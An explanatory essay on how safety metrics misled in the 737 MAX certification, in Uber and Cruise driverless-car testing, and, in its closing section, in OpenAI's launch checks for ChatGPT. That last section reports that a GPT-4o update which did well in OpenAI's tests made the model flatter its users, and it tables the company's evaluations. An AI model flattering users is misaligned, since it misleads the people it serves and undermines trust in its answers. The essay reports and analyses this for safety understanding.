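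A separate analysis, which traced the effects of a broken sensor through the aircraft, should have caught the problem. Boeing examined what it considered the worst case, in which one angle sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already classed this combination as catastrophic but extremely improbable, so it did not repeat the analysis when it added MCAS. It did not analyse false readings from a single sensor, which were much more likely and started both accidents.

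### Assumptions about pilots

The "major" rating for an MCAS failure depended on pilots dealing with it. Boeing assumed they would readily recognize an unintended movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without unusual skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately correct the stabilizer to relieve the force on the controls and follow the memorized procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for all its models. They were also consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

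The guidance allowed one second for a pilot to recognize a fault and three more to react. It was meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and have to wait before responding so that the test is not too easy. Manufacturers had come to use the same four seconds to predict how quickly airline crews would respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure, but it did find a NASA experiment in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. The three-second allowance dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Under the FAA's rules, a manufacturer had to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than one second.

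The hazard depended on how quickly the pilot responded. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who responded after four seconds would face an error of about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing considered manageable. After eight seconds, the error would be twice as large. Although reaction time is not part of a sensor's failure rate, it determined what failure rate was acceptable.

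Boeing tested its rating in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it. Pilots responded to the heavier controls, the falling nose and the turning trim wheel. The engineers did not simulate a fault that would cause the movement, such as a false angle-of-attack reading, which also shakes the control column and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings, each with its own checklist. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alarms might affect pilots' responses. All three crews that faced the fault, including the one that landed safely, responded differently than Boeing had assumed.

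This was a failure of construct validity. The simulator sessions measured how quickly pilots corrected a moving stabilizer when little else was wrong. Boeing used the results as evidence about pilots who also had to work out whether they were stalling and which instruments to trust.

### A stronger MCAS under the same rating

The original MCAS activated only at high speed, in manoeuvres that passengers would hardly ever experience, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees each time. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees.

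Raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS reaches 0.6 degrees in little more than two seconds. It would have stopped before the four seconds were up, so after a single activation, a pilot who reacted late would have faced the same error as one who reacted on time. Reaching 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds, and a pilot who hesitated for that long would face more than twice the error of one who reacted in four.

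Accounts differ on how carefully Boeing reconsidered the rating. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the change in a simulator and that Boeing left the rating as it was, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of risks or failures for any later version of the software. Both accounts can be true, since Boeing could have checked the change informally in a simulator without reopening the formal analysis. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case. The safety analysis still described the version without the low-speed function, so the FAA's engineers would have been reading about a weaker system than the one they were certifying.

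Boeing also had to decide whether repeated activations were worse than one. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his own corrections. One engineer told a colleague that he did not think this was a safety matter, although a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could eventually end up with the stabilizer far out of position. A meeting that month concluded that no redesign was necessary. Boeing reasoned that the crew would fully undo each activation before the next, so the tenth would be no more dangerous than the first. But if the crew undoes only part of each movement, the stabilizer ends up further out of position each time. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations without any correction, the controls became too heavy to move.

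### The ten-second test

In Boeing's simulator in 2012, one pilot, helped by good teamwork, dealt with an unintended MCAS activation in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and judged the result catastrophic, because the aircraft had picked up too much speed to recover. An engineer then asked two test pilots whether to rate the failure as hazardous, assuming pilots would know about the system and respond quickly, or as catastrophic because "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

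Boeing kept the lower rating for that condition. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA wrote, reviewed or received them. The House committee found no sign that anyone passed the result to the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, said he learned of it only in 2020, while preparing for an interview with the committee's staff. He added that he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene.

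The test showed that the severity of the failure depended on the reaction time, and that a professional test pilot could take more than twice the assumed time. A single slow response does not show how often airline pilots would be slow, and the test involved a steep turn, in which the aircraft has less margin than in ordinary flight. The natural next step would have been to measure the reactions of many ordinary crews with all the alarms sounding. If even one crew in a hundred had failed to recover, the "major" rating would have been hard to defend.

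Boeing also made pilots less likely to recognize an MCAS malfunction. The engineer who raised the question in 2012 had assumed that pilots would know about MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and an FAA official who did not know about the new, stronger version agreed. Most MAX pilots learned that MCAS existed only after the Lion Air crash.

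### Boeing's account and the FAA's part

Boeing maintained that it had followed the rules. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, it reviewed the analyses it had not updated or performed and found no violations. It told the House committee that a group of engineers and pilots had considered a faulty sensor that triggered MCAS repeatedly, and had judged that crews could manage with familiar techniques. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, said Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual to give pilots what they needed to fly rather than details of the system. Another Boeing official told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that MCAS did not really depend on a single component, because the "function and trained pilot are part of the system".

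This defence has some merit, because airliners do depend on pilots to handle many failures, and it would be impossible to design one that did not. But if the pilot is the backup, the calculation should include the pilot's chance of failing as well as the sensor's. Boeing used a rule that in effect set the pilot's chance of failing to zero instead of estimating it. Pilots who did not know about MCAS were poorly placed to serve as its backup.

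Boeing also says that it told the FAA several times about the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The Transportation Department's Inspector General partly confirms this. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the Inspector General's findings that flight test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. Boeing had submitted no certification documents that described it in detail. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* covers a second report by the Inspector General, which found that Boeing's briefings had mentioned the change but minimized its significance.

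Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Notes from a 2013 meeting include a warning of "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was new, and a recommendation to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, which was technically accurate. The House committee considers it difficult to know whether Boeing's omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement. The notes concern how Boeing described MCAS, not how it rated the hazard, so they are better evidence that Boeing avoided scrutiny than that it manipulated the rating.

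The scrutiny Boeing received came largely from its own staff. US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who then act on the agency's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It initially kept approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, shortly before it certified the aircraft. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organization. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliners.

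Many countries delegate such work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider the amount of delegation unsafe in itself. It criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's analysis independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. Its members believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but this is uncertain because the FAA's own guidance supported several of the assumptions an inspector would have needed to question.

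The FAA was therefore responsible for the scale, for the untested four-second assumption and for accepting Boeing's rating. Boeing was responsible for the rating itself, for simulator tests without the alarms, for the outdated safety analysis and for withholding the ten-second result. The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, blames both organizations severely. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Two of their leaders argued in *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (Air Freight News, 2020) that the FAA had followed its process, but that it and Boeing had to reconsider the assumptions. These positions are closer than they sound, because the FAA's own unfinished review after the first crash found no breach of the regulations, which casts doubt on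 the regulations themselves.

### The forecast after the first crash

On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the fault and the correct response to the MAX's flight manual. In December it estimated that if this were the only remedy, a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over about 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which the FAA expected to be ready by July 2019.

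The decision to keep the MAX flying is easier to understand given the risk over the months before the repair, though it looks reckless beside the figure of 15 crashes. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years and 15 of them crash, there is one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 MAXs were in service before July 2019, so over seven months they would fly at most about 230 aircraft-years, giving roughly a 2% chance of a crash before the repair. This is a rough calculation, and the risk would be higher if the fleet grew slowly towards 4,800, since the same 15 crashes would then fall within fewer aircraft-years.

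But the FAA's estimate also assumed that only one in 100 pilots would fail to respond correctly. The expected number of crashes is proportional to this figure, so if half of all crews failed, the 2% would become about one expected crash before July.

By December 2018 investigators knew of two flights with the fault, one of which had crashed. If crews failed to recover only once in 100 such flights, as the FAA assumed, the chance of at least one crash in two flights would be only 2%. After the Ethiopian crash the count was two crashes in three flights, which would have a chance of about 3 in 10,000. Other crews may have overcome the fault without anyone recording it, which would weaken this evidence. Still, the FAA had some evidence in December that its assumption was too optimistic. The Ethiopian crew crashed even though the agency had already published the procedure for handling the fault.

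It is unclear how far up the FAA the estimate went. The agency's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the House committee that he did not know the estimate's details. He answered a question about the decision to rely on crews until the repair by saying that pilots are part of the system. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes. The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, after every other civil aviation authority had done so.

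The repair made the aircraft much less dependent on a quick response from pilots. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes new software that uses both flight control computers at the same time, and MCAS now compares both angle sensors. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft. Neither repair required a new discovery about sensors. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA had already asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor.

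### The 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now validate the assumptions about human behaviour in a safety assessment before it delegates the review, except for routine tasks, if the assessment covers a feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Manufacturers must tell the agency about any system that operates critical flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with these employees' work.

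The rule on human behaviour addresses the main fault in the MAX's certification, but it covers only features whose failure could be hazardous or worse. A manufacturer that assumes too much of pilots may rate a failure as merely major, and the FAA would then have to question that rating before the law required it to question the assumption. The rule would probably have covered MCAS anyway, since Boeing rated its failure as hazardous in steep turns. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had suggested a broader check, in which the FAA would examine every major hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response to see whether it could be catastrophic.

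In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing's reorganization of its delegated staff had made them more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example through decisions about pay. It also found that Boeing gave human factors less attention than their importance to safety warranted. The panel examined Boeing's organization and safety culture rather than the accuracy of individual hazard ratings, so its findings are only indirect evidence of whether those ratings have improved.

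## 2016 to 2024: Uber and Cruise driverless cars

Boeing had to keep each failure below a limit set by its regulator, but developers of driverless cars in the United States had no such limit because federal vehicle standards did not cover the behaviour of driving software. The natural standard was the human driver, and people cared most about deaths. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they killed no more people than human drivers did.

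### Too few deaths to count

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States. Dividing 3 by this rate, as the zero-failure bound requires, gives 275 million miles. A fleet that covers this distance without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

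Even this is optimistic. A fleet exactly as safe as people would expect three deaths over the distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of finishing without one. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far a fleet that really was 20% safer than people would have to drive for the difference to show up in its death rate, with an 80% chance of success. The same hundred cars would need about 500 years. Events that happen more often take less driving to measure:

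| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Google's fleet, one of the most experienced at the time, had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years. Such distances were too short for any developer to draw useful conclusions about deaths. But test cars had minor collisions fairly often, and their safety drivers took over even more often, so developers could report those events within months.

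The rate for human drivers is also less certain than it appears in the table. It had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and the true number of crashes may be about twice the number reported. A developer could therefore choose among several defensible human baselines.

### Miles between interventions

California required companies that tested driverless cars to report every "disengagement", when the safety driver took over or the software handed back control. The number of miles driven per disengagement rises as the car improves. Chen and Shladover point out in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) that the state never defined disengagements precisely enough for companies to report them consistently.

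Disengagement rates could vary greatly depending on what a company counted. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported 124 disengagements in 636,000 miles over the year to November 2016, or one every 5,100 miles. It left out many thousands that it considered routine. Uber's internal count for one week in March 2017 was roughly one intervention per mile, but Uber said this could include handovers near the end of a trip. If Waymo had left out 10,000 routine disengagements, its full count would have been one every 63 miles, and Uber's rate would have been about 60 times Waymo's instead of about 5,000 times.

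The disengagement count also depends on the safety driver. A cautious driver who takes over early makes the car look worse, and one looking at a phone makes it look better. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) reports that Robbie Miller, a former Uber manager, called miles per disengagement "not meaningful in terms of safety" and accused companies of inflating it.

Waymo later tried to fix the measure. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company simulated what would have happened if safety drivers had not taken over, and counted the predicted contacts along with the real ones. This comes closer to measuring harm, if the simulator correctly predicts what the car and everyone around it would have done.

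### Uber's crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Uber's own metrics do not seem to have looked good before the crash.

Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes three measures Uber tracked. Uber counted all interventions, "critical" interventions, in which the software handed back control or the driver prevented a likely collision, and "bad experiences", such as hard braking or a jerk that might startle a passenger. In one week of March 2017, the cars on one Arizona route went 449 miles without a critical intervention but had a bad experience every 7 miles. On another route, they went 2 miles between bad experiences and 0.67 miles between interventions of any kind.

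A year later, Uber was reportedly aiming for 13 miles per intervention in Arizona and having trouble reaching it. Business Insider and 12 News both took this from the same *New York Times* article, so they count as one source. The report is plausible given the 2017 figures. Miller had also warned Uber's management by email five days before the crash. Fortune (2018) quotes the leaked email, in which he complained that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February. The Tempe crash therefore fails one of the tests for a case where a disaster followed a good metric.

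A target for ride quality shaped the design of Uber's self-driving car. In November 2017 Uber's self-driving unit was preparing a demonstration, and managers also wanted to impress the new chief executive with a ride. A product document set a target of no more than one bad experience per ride. Two days later, according to Business Insider, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. A few weeks later they restored some of its ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

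The software often detected obstacles that were not there. The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains that engineers can always make a ride smoother by having the car brake for fewer things, but some of those things will be people. The engineers gave safety as their reason, arguing that braking hard for a false alarm can cause a crash and that in a real emergency the safety driver would already have taken over. The timing and the employees' accounts suggest that the comfort target played a part, but the email did not give it as a reason.

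The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The software first placed her partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

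Once the software recognized an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check that the danger was real or to let the driver take over, but it didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After that second, it would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

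The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers. Uber's design, like that of the 737 MAX, depended on a person reacting in time. Its metric was a poor check on whether that person would, because a driver who never looks up records no interventions. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", since drivers who feel pressure to improve the figure may hesitate to take control.

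### Cruise's million miles

Cruise began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a safety driver in September 2021 and started charging for rides in June 2022. These rides had no safety-driver interventions to count, so Cruise reported collisions instead and used its collision record to justify growth. General Motors had told investors that safety would be the "gating metric" as Cruise expanded. In April 2023, Cruise announced that its cars had proved safer on average than human drivers over their first million driverless miles, and that it was more committed than ever to expanding across the country and abroad.

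The announcement contained three comparisons with human ride-hail drivers. Cruise revised them after publishing a more precise baseline in Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. The last column below is a calculation from the published percentages, not Cruise's own tally:

| Type of collision | First claim | Later human baseline, per million miles | Revised claim | Implied number for Cruise |
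|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% fewer | 64.9 | 65% fewer | 23 |
| Cruise car contributed most | 92% fewer | 32.45 | 94% fewer | 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 73% fewer | 11.76 | 74% fewer | 3 |

Cruise listed 36 collisions but seems to have counted only 23 of them in its comparison with human drivers. Its first baseline was roughly one human collision every 20,000 miles, or 50 per million, and 54% fewer than 50 is 23. The later baseline was 64.9 per million, and 65% fewer than that is also about 23. If Cruise had used all 36 collisions, its cars would have had 28% fewer than the first baseline and 45% fewer than the second.

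Cruise's description of its method offers a likely explanation. Its cars can detect "the lightest tap of a hand", while the recorders in the human drivers' cars missed many light contacts. Cruise therefore tried to count only collisions that would also have shown up in the human data. It judged this from how the vehicles moved, whether safety features such as airbags had deployed, and the official collision reports.

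A fair comparison requires some filtering of this kind. But here it raised the figure in the first claim from 28% to 54%, so the result depended heavily on the cut-offs Cruise chose. The announcement named the factors but did not give the cut-offs, so readers could not repeat the selection.

The other two rows depend even more on judgement. Cruise investigated each of its own collisions and decided who had contributed more. For the human drivers it used a flat 50%, reasoning that most crashes involve two vehicles and that one party is generally the main cause. Its review of some of the human crashes found a share slightly above 50%, so the figure seems reasonable. But a developer that studies its own crashes closely has more chances to find that somebody else was at fault.

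Cruise first defined a meaningful risk of injury as a need for medical examination or treatment. The later baseline counted human drivers' crashes above a severity level based mainly on a change in speed of about 5 miles per hour. If Cruise applied one definition to its own cars and the other to human drivers, the 74% figure compares different kinds of crashes.

### The choice of human baseline

The human figures came from ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. The University of Michigan followed 1,149 vehicles over more than 5 million miles, and Virginia Tech followed 89 vehicles with more precise instruments over about half a million miles. Some vehicles were in both groups, which let the researchers estimate how many crashes each method had missed, using a statistical model that Cruise had developed. They estimated that the drivers had one crash every 15,414 miles.

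Chen and Shladover found two problems with this estimate. The researchers who made it may have counted some crashes twice when the two sets of records did not quite match. They also had high confidence in a crash rate for a small part of the city, but used a higher rate for the whole city. Both problems would make human drivers look worse and Cruise look better.

Chen and Shladover made their own comparison, using trips by Uber's human drivers in San Francisco in 2020 as the baseline. Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than these drivers and Waymo's had a lower one, but the researchers considered the data too sparse for a conclusion about either. Their baseline also has weaknesses that make human drivers look safer. It relies on crashes that Uber reported to the state, which probably omit many minor ones, and 2020 was an unusual year for traffic.

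Cruise's cars crashed 65% less often than people, or more often than people, depending on which San Francisco ride-hail drivers they are compared with. Both results are possible without anyone falsifying data. A crash rate that Miller considered unacceptable at Uber in 2018 was almost exactly the rate that Cruise's baseline later assigned to ordinary human drivers. He had told Uber in an email that its cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". Uber's cars had safety drivers on board, however, and the two counts may have covered different kinds of contact.

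### One injury in a million miles

The uncertainty in Cruise's figure of one injury collision in a million miles can be calculated exactly. If the true rate is *λ* injury collisions per million miles, the chance of seeing none over a million miles is e^(−*λ*) and the chance of seeing exactly one is *λ*e^(−*λ*).

To find the highest rate still compatible with the result, suppose that Cruise was lucky, and set the chance of seeing one or none at 2.5%:

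(1 + *λ*) e^(−*λ*) = 0.025

The solution is *λ* ≈ 5.6. For the lowest rate, suppose that Cruise was unlucky, and set the chance of seeing at least one at 2.5%:

1 − e^(−*λ*) = 0.025

This gives *λ* ≈ 0.03. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 injury collisions per million miles, so its upper end is about 220 times its lower end. The national human rate in RAND's table is 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. The comparison is only rough, because RAND's figure counts injured people rather than collisions and includes rural roads. On these figures, Cruise's single injury is consistent with a car anywhere from thirty times safer than the human rate to seven times more dangerous.

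The larger counts are more informative. For the three collisions that carried a meaningful risk of injury, the same method gives a rate of 0.6 to 8.8 per million miles, which is 25% to 95% below the human baseline. For all 23 collisions, the reduction is 47% to 78%. These ranges don't account for any error in the baseline. But if we accept Cruise's counts and baseline, its cars probably did have fewer minor collisions than ride-hail drivers, and luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

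Cruise cited another RAND study, which estimated that cars only 10% safer than people could prevent 600,000 American deaths over 35 years, and wrote that it appeared to be "on track to far exceed this projected safety benefit". At the human rate, a million miles of driving results in an average of 0.01 deaths, so a million miles is too few to show whether driverless cars cause fewer. Cruise had inferred a reduction in deaths from its record on minor collisions, without evidence that the two are related in driverless cars as they are in cars with human drivers.

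### The crash of October 2, 2023

Two firms that Cruise hired investigated the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its published analysis is heavily redacted. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two accounts. The times below come from Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and count from the moment when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

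| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman steps into a crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car has a green light and is accelerating towards her. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane for the next one, where a Nissan is approaching. |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 miles per hour. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her. |
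| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour. A front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath it. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on. |

The software could have responded earlier at several points. While the woman was crossing in front of the car, it more than doubled its speed because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software then predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide. A camera on the car recorded the Nissan hitting her, and the car later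 sped up slightly. Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented the second impact.

The car eventually braked because something was in the road ahead, though the software no longer recognized a pedestrian there. According to Carrier Management (2024), the car then failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The collision system registered a side impact. After such a collision, the software was supposed to move the car out of traffic to a "minimal risk condition." The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

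The Cruise car dragged the woman at up to 7.7 miles per hour and could have gone as far as 100 feet. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, it stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against her leg, and the software mistook the resulting difference in wheel speeds for a faulty sensor. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. The woman survived with severe injuries.

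Exponent, a consultant Cruise was paying, conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. The concession is persuasive because Exponent was working for Cruise. Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making any car that hit a pedestrian wait for remote confirmation before moving again.

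### Why the collision rate missed it

A collision rate counts how often a car hits something, regardless of what the car does after contact. The Cruise car dragged the woman 20 feet, but the crash counted as one collision, just as it would have if the car had stopped and stayed where it was.

The rate of injury collisions does not reflect the dragging either. The woman was probably hurt before the car moved off, so the crash would have counted as one injury collision whether or not the car then dragged her. A metric that recorded the severity of injuries could have reflected the dragging, but only after it had happened.

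To learn beforehand how its cars behaved after a collision, Cruise would have needed to count collisions instead of miles. Its first million miles included only 36. Even if the cars had responded correctly every time, that record would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 8%. Only five of the collisions involved pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside a vehicle, and five correct responses would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. In all five, the person had run into a stationary Cruise car, so the first million miles never tested what a car would do with a person underneath it.

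Cruise could have tested this beforehand by placing a dummy under a car on a closed track or by simulating the sensor readings. The fix was fairly simple. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and told NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on October 2.

The crash was the most severe in Cruise's history, but it barely affected the company's safety metric. Cruise said its cars had driven over five million miles by then. At the later human baseline, ride-hail drivers would have had about 59 collisions with a meaningful risk of injury over that distance, so one more collision would have changed Cruise's 74% figure by less than two percentage points. It might not have changed the 94% figure, which covered only collisions to which the Cruise car had contributed more than the other party, because the police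 considered the Nissan's driver most at fault.

Cruise's leaders used the record in this way. The day after the crash, members of the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer refused to do so. Koopman quotes Vogt as calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and weighing it against "the overall driving and safety records". Such events were rare, but in the only known case of a person ending up under a Cruise car, the car drove on, and the software in the rest of the fleet had the same fault.

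### What Cruise already knew

Cruise had received many warnings about its cars, although most concerned other kinds of behaviour. Its cars had repeatedly blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. One rear-ended a city bus in March 2023. In August, a week after the state allowed Cruise to expand its paid service, another collided with a fire engine and a passenger was hurt. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then asked the company to halve its fleet.

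A collision rate would not have included some of these problems, such as a car blocking an ambulance without hitting anything. The complaints may even have made the dragging more likely. Koopman suggests that a company under heavy criticism for stranded cars would have a reason to make them clear the road quickly, though he presents this as a possibility, not an established motive.

Cruise had also identified 2,759 reports about how its cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after collisions, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing record of a federal investigation. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five were collisions, and three caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person.

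Conflicts without contact are much more common than collisions, so Cruise could have used them as an early measure of how its cars behaved around people. Cruise may have done so internally, but its public safety record included only collisions. The count of three injuries is also hard to reconcile with Cruise's statement that October 2 was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. NHTSA did not date the collisions, and some may have happened outside those miles.

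Cruise could learn from single events when it chose to. The one injury in its first million miles happened when a Cruise car was turning left and a speeding driver went straight from a turning lane. The police held the other driver responsible, but Cruise still changed its software.

### The human driver who struck first

Cruise's main defence, that a human driver had caused the accident, was true of the first impact. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan, whose driver fled the scene. Early news reports had left the Nissan out, and Cruise was right to correct them. Cruise staff also thought it unreasonable to expect a car to foresee that a pedestrian would be thrown into its lane from the next one, and one of them called the scenario an "insane hypothetical".

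The argument is strongest for the last second before the Cruise car hit the woman, when many human drivers would also have failed to stop. It does not cover the dragging, because the Cruise software moved the car while she was under it, whoever had put her there.

The defence also fits badly with how Cruise had presented its metric. The company compared its cars with human drivers on all collisions, whoever caused them, and said that a driverless car has a special responsibility towards pedestrians. A safe car has to cope with other people's mistakes, because much of driving involves responding to them. But one terrible crash in five million miles does not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall, because that distance is too short to prove the comparison either way. Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, estimated that it would take more than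 100 million miles to prove they were safer, and compared claiming victory after five million to receiving a medal about a mile into a marathon.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

Regulators acted mainly because Cruise did not tell them that its car had dragged the woman. Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as a minor collision, then raised it to the highest severity level about an hour and forty minutes later. By the next morning, more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging. Cruise showed officials a video of the crash that day but did not mention the dragging, and in several meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Its first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

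Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead. The firm interviewed Cruise's people but not the regulators. Cruise's own staff decided how severe a crash was and what to write in the report, which matters more than intent to anyone who relies on crash statistics.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The company soon stopped driverless operations everywhere, and Vogt resigned. Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened inquiries. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting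 a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, none of Cruise's driving software was in use on public roads.

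## 2024 to 2026: ChatGPT's launch tests, flattery and self-harm

Collisions usually leave evidence that anyone can inspect, but harm from a chatbot's reply is harder to identify because it depends on who read the reply and what came earlier in the conversation. OpenAI put the language model GPT-4o into its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024 and made GPT-5 the default in August 2025. In April 2025, an update that had done well in OpenAI's tests caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, partly over how it had tested GPT-4o's replies about self-harm.

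### OpenAI's launch checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the company made before it released an update:

| Check | What OpenAI did | Could it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scored the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Expert spot checks | Had experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaved | At OpenAI's discretion |
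| Safety evaluations | Tested mainly whether the model would help a malicious user, and also how it answered questions on topics such as suicide | Yes, but tests for false statements and deception mostly tracked progress |
| A/B tests | Gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage | At OpenAI's discretion |

For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tested for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to make the models misbehave.

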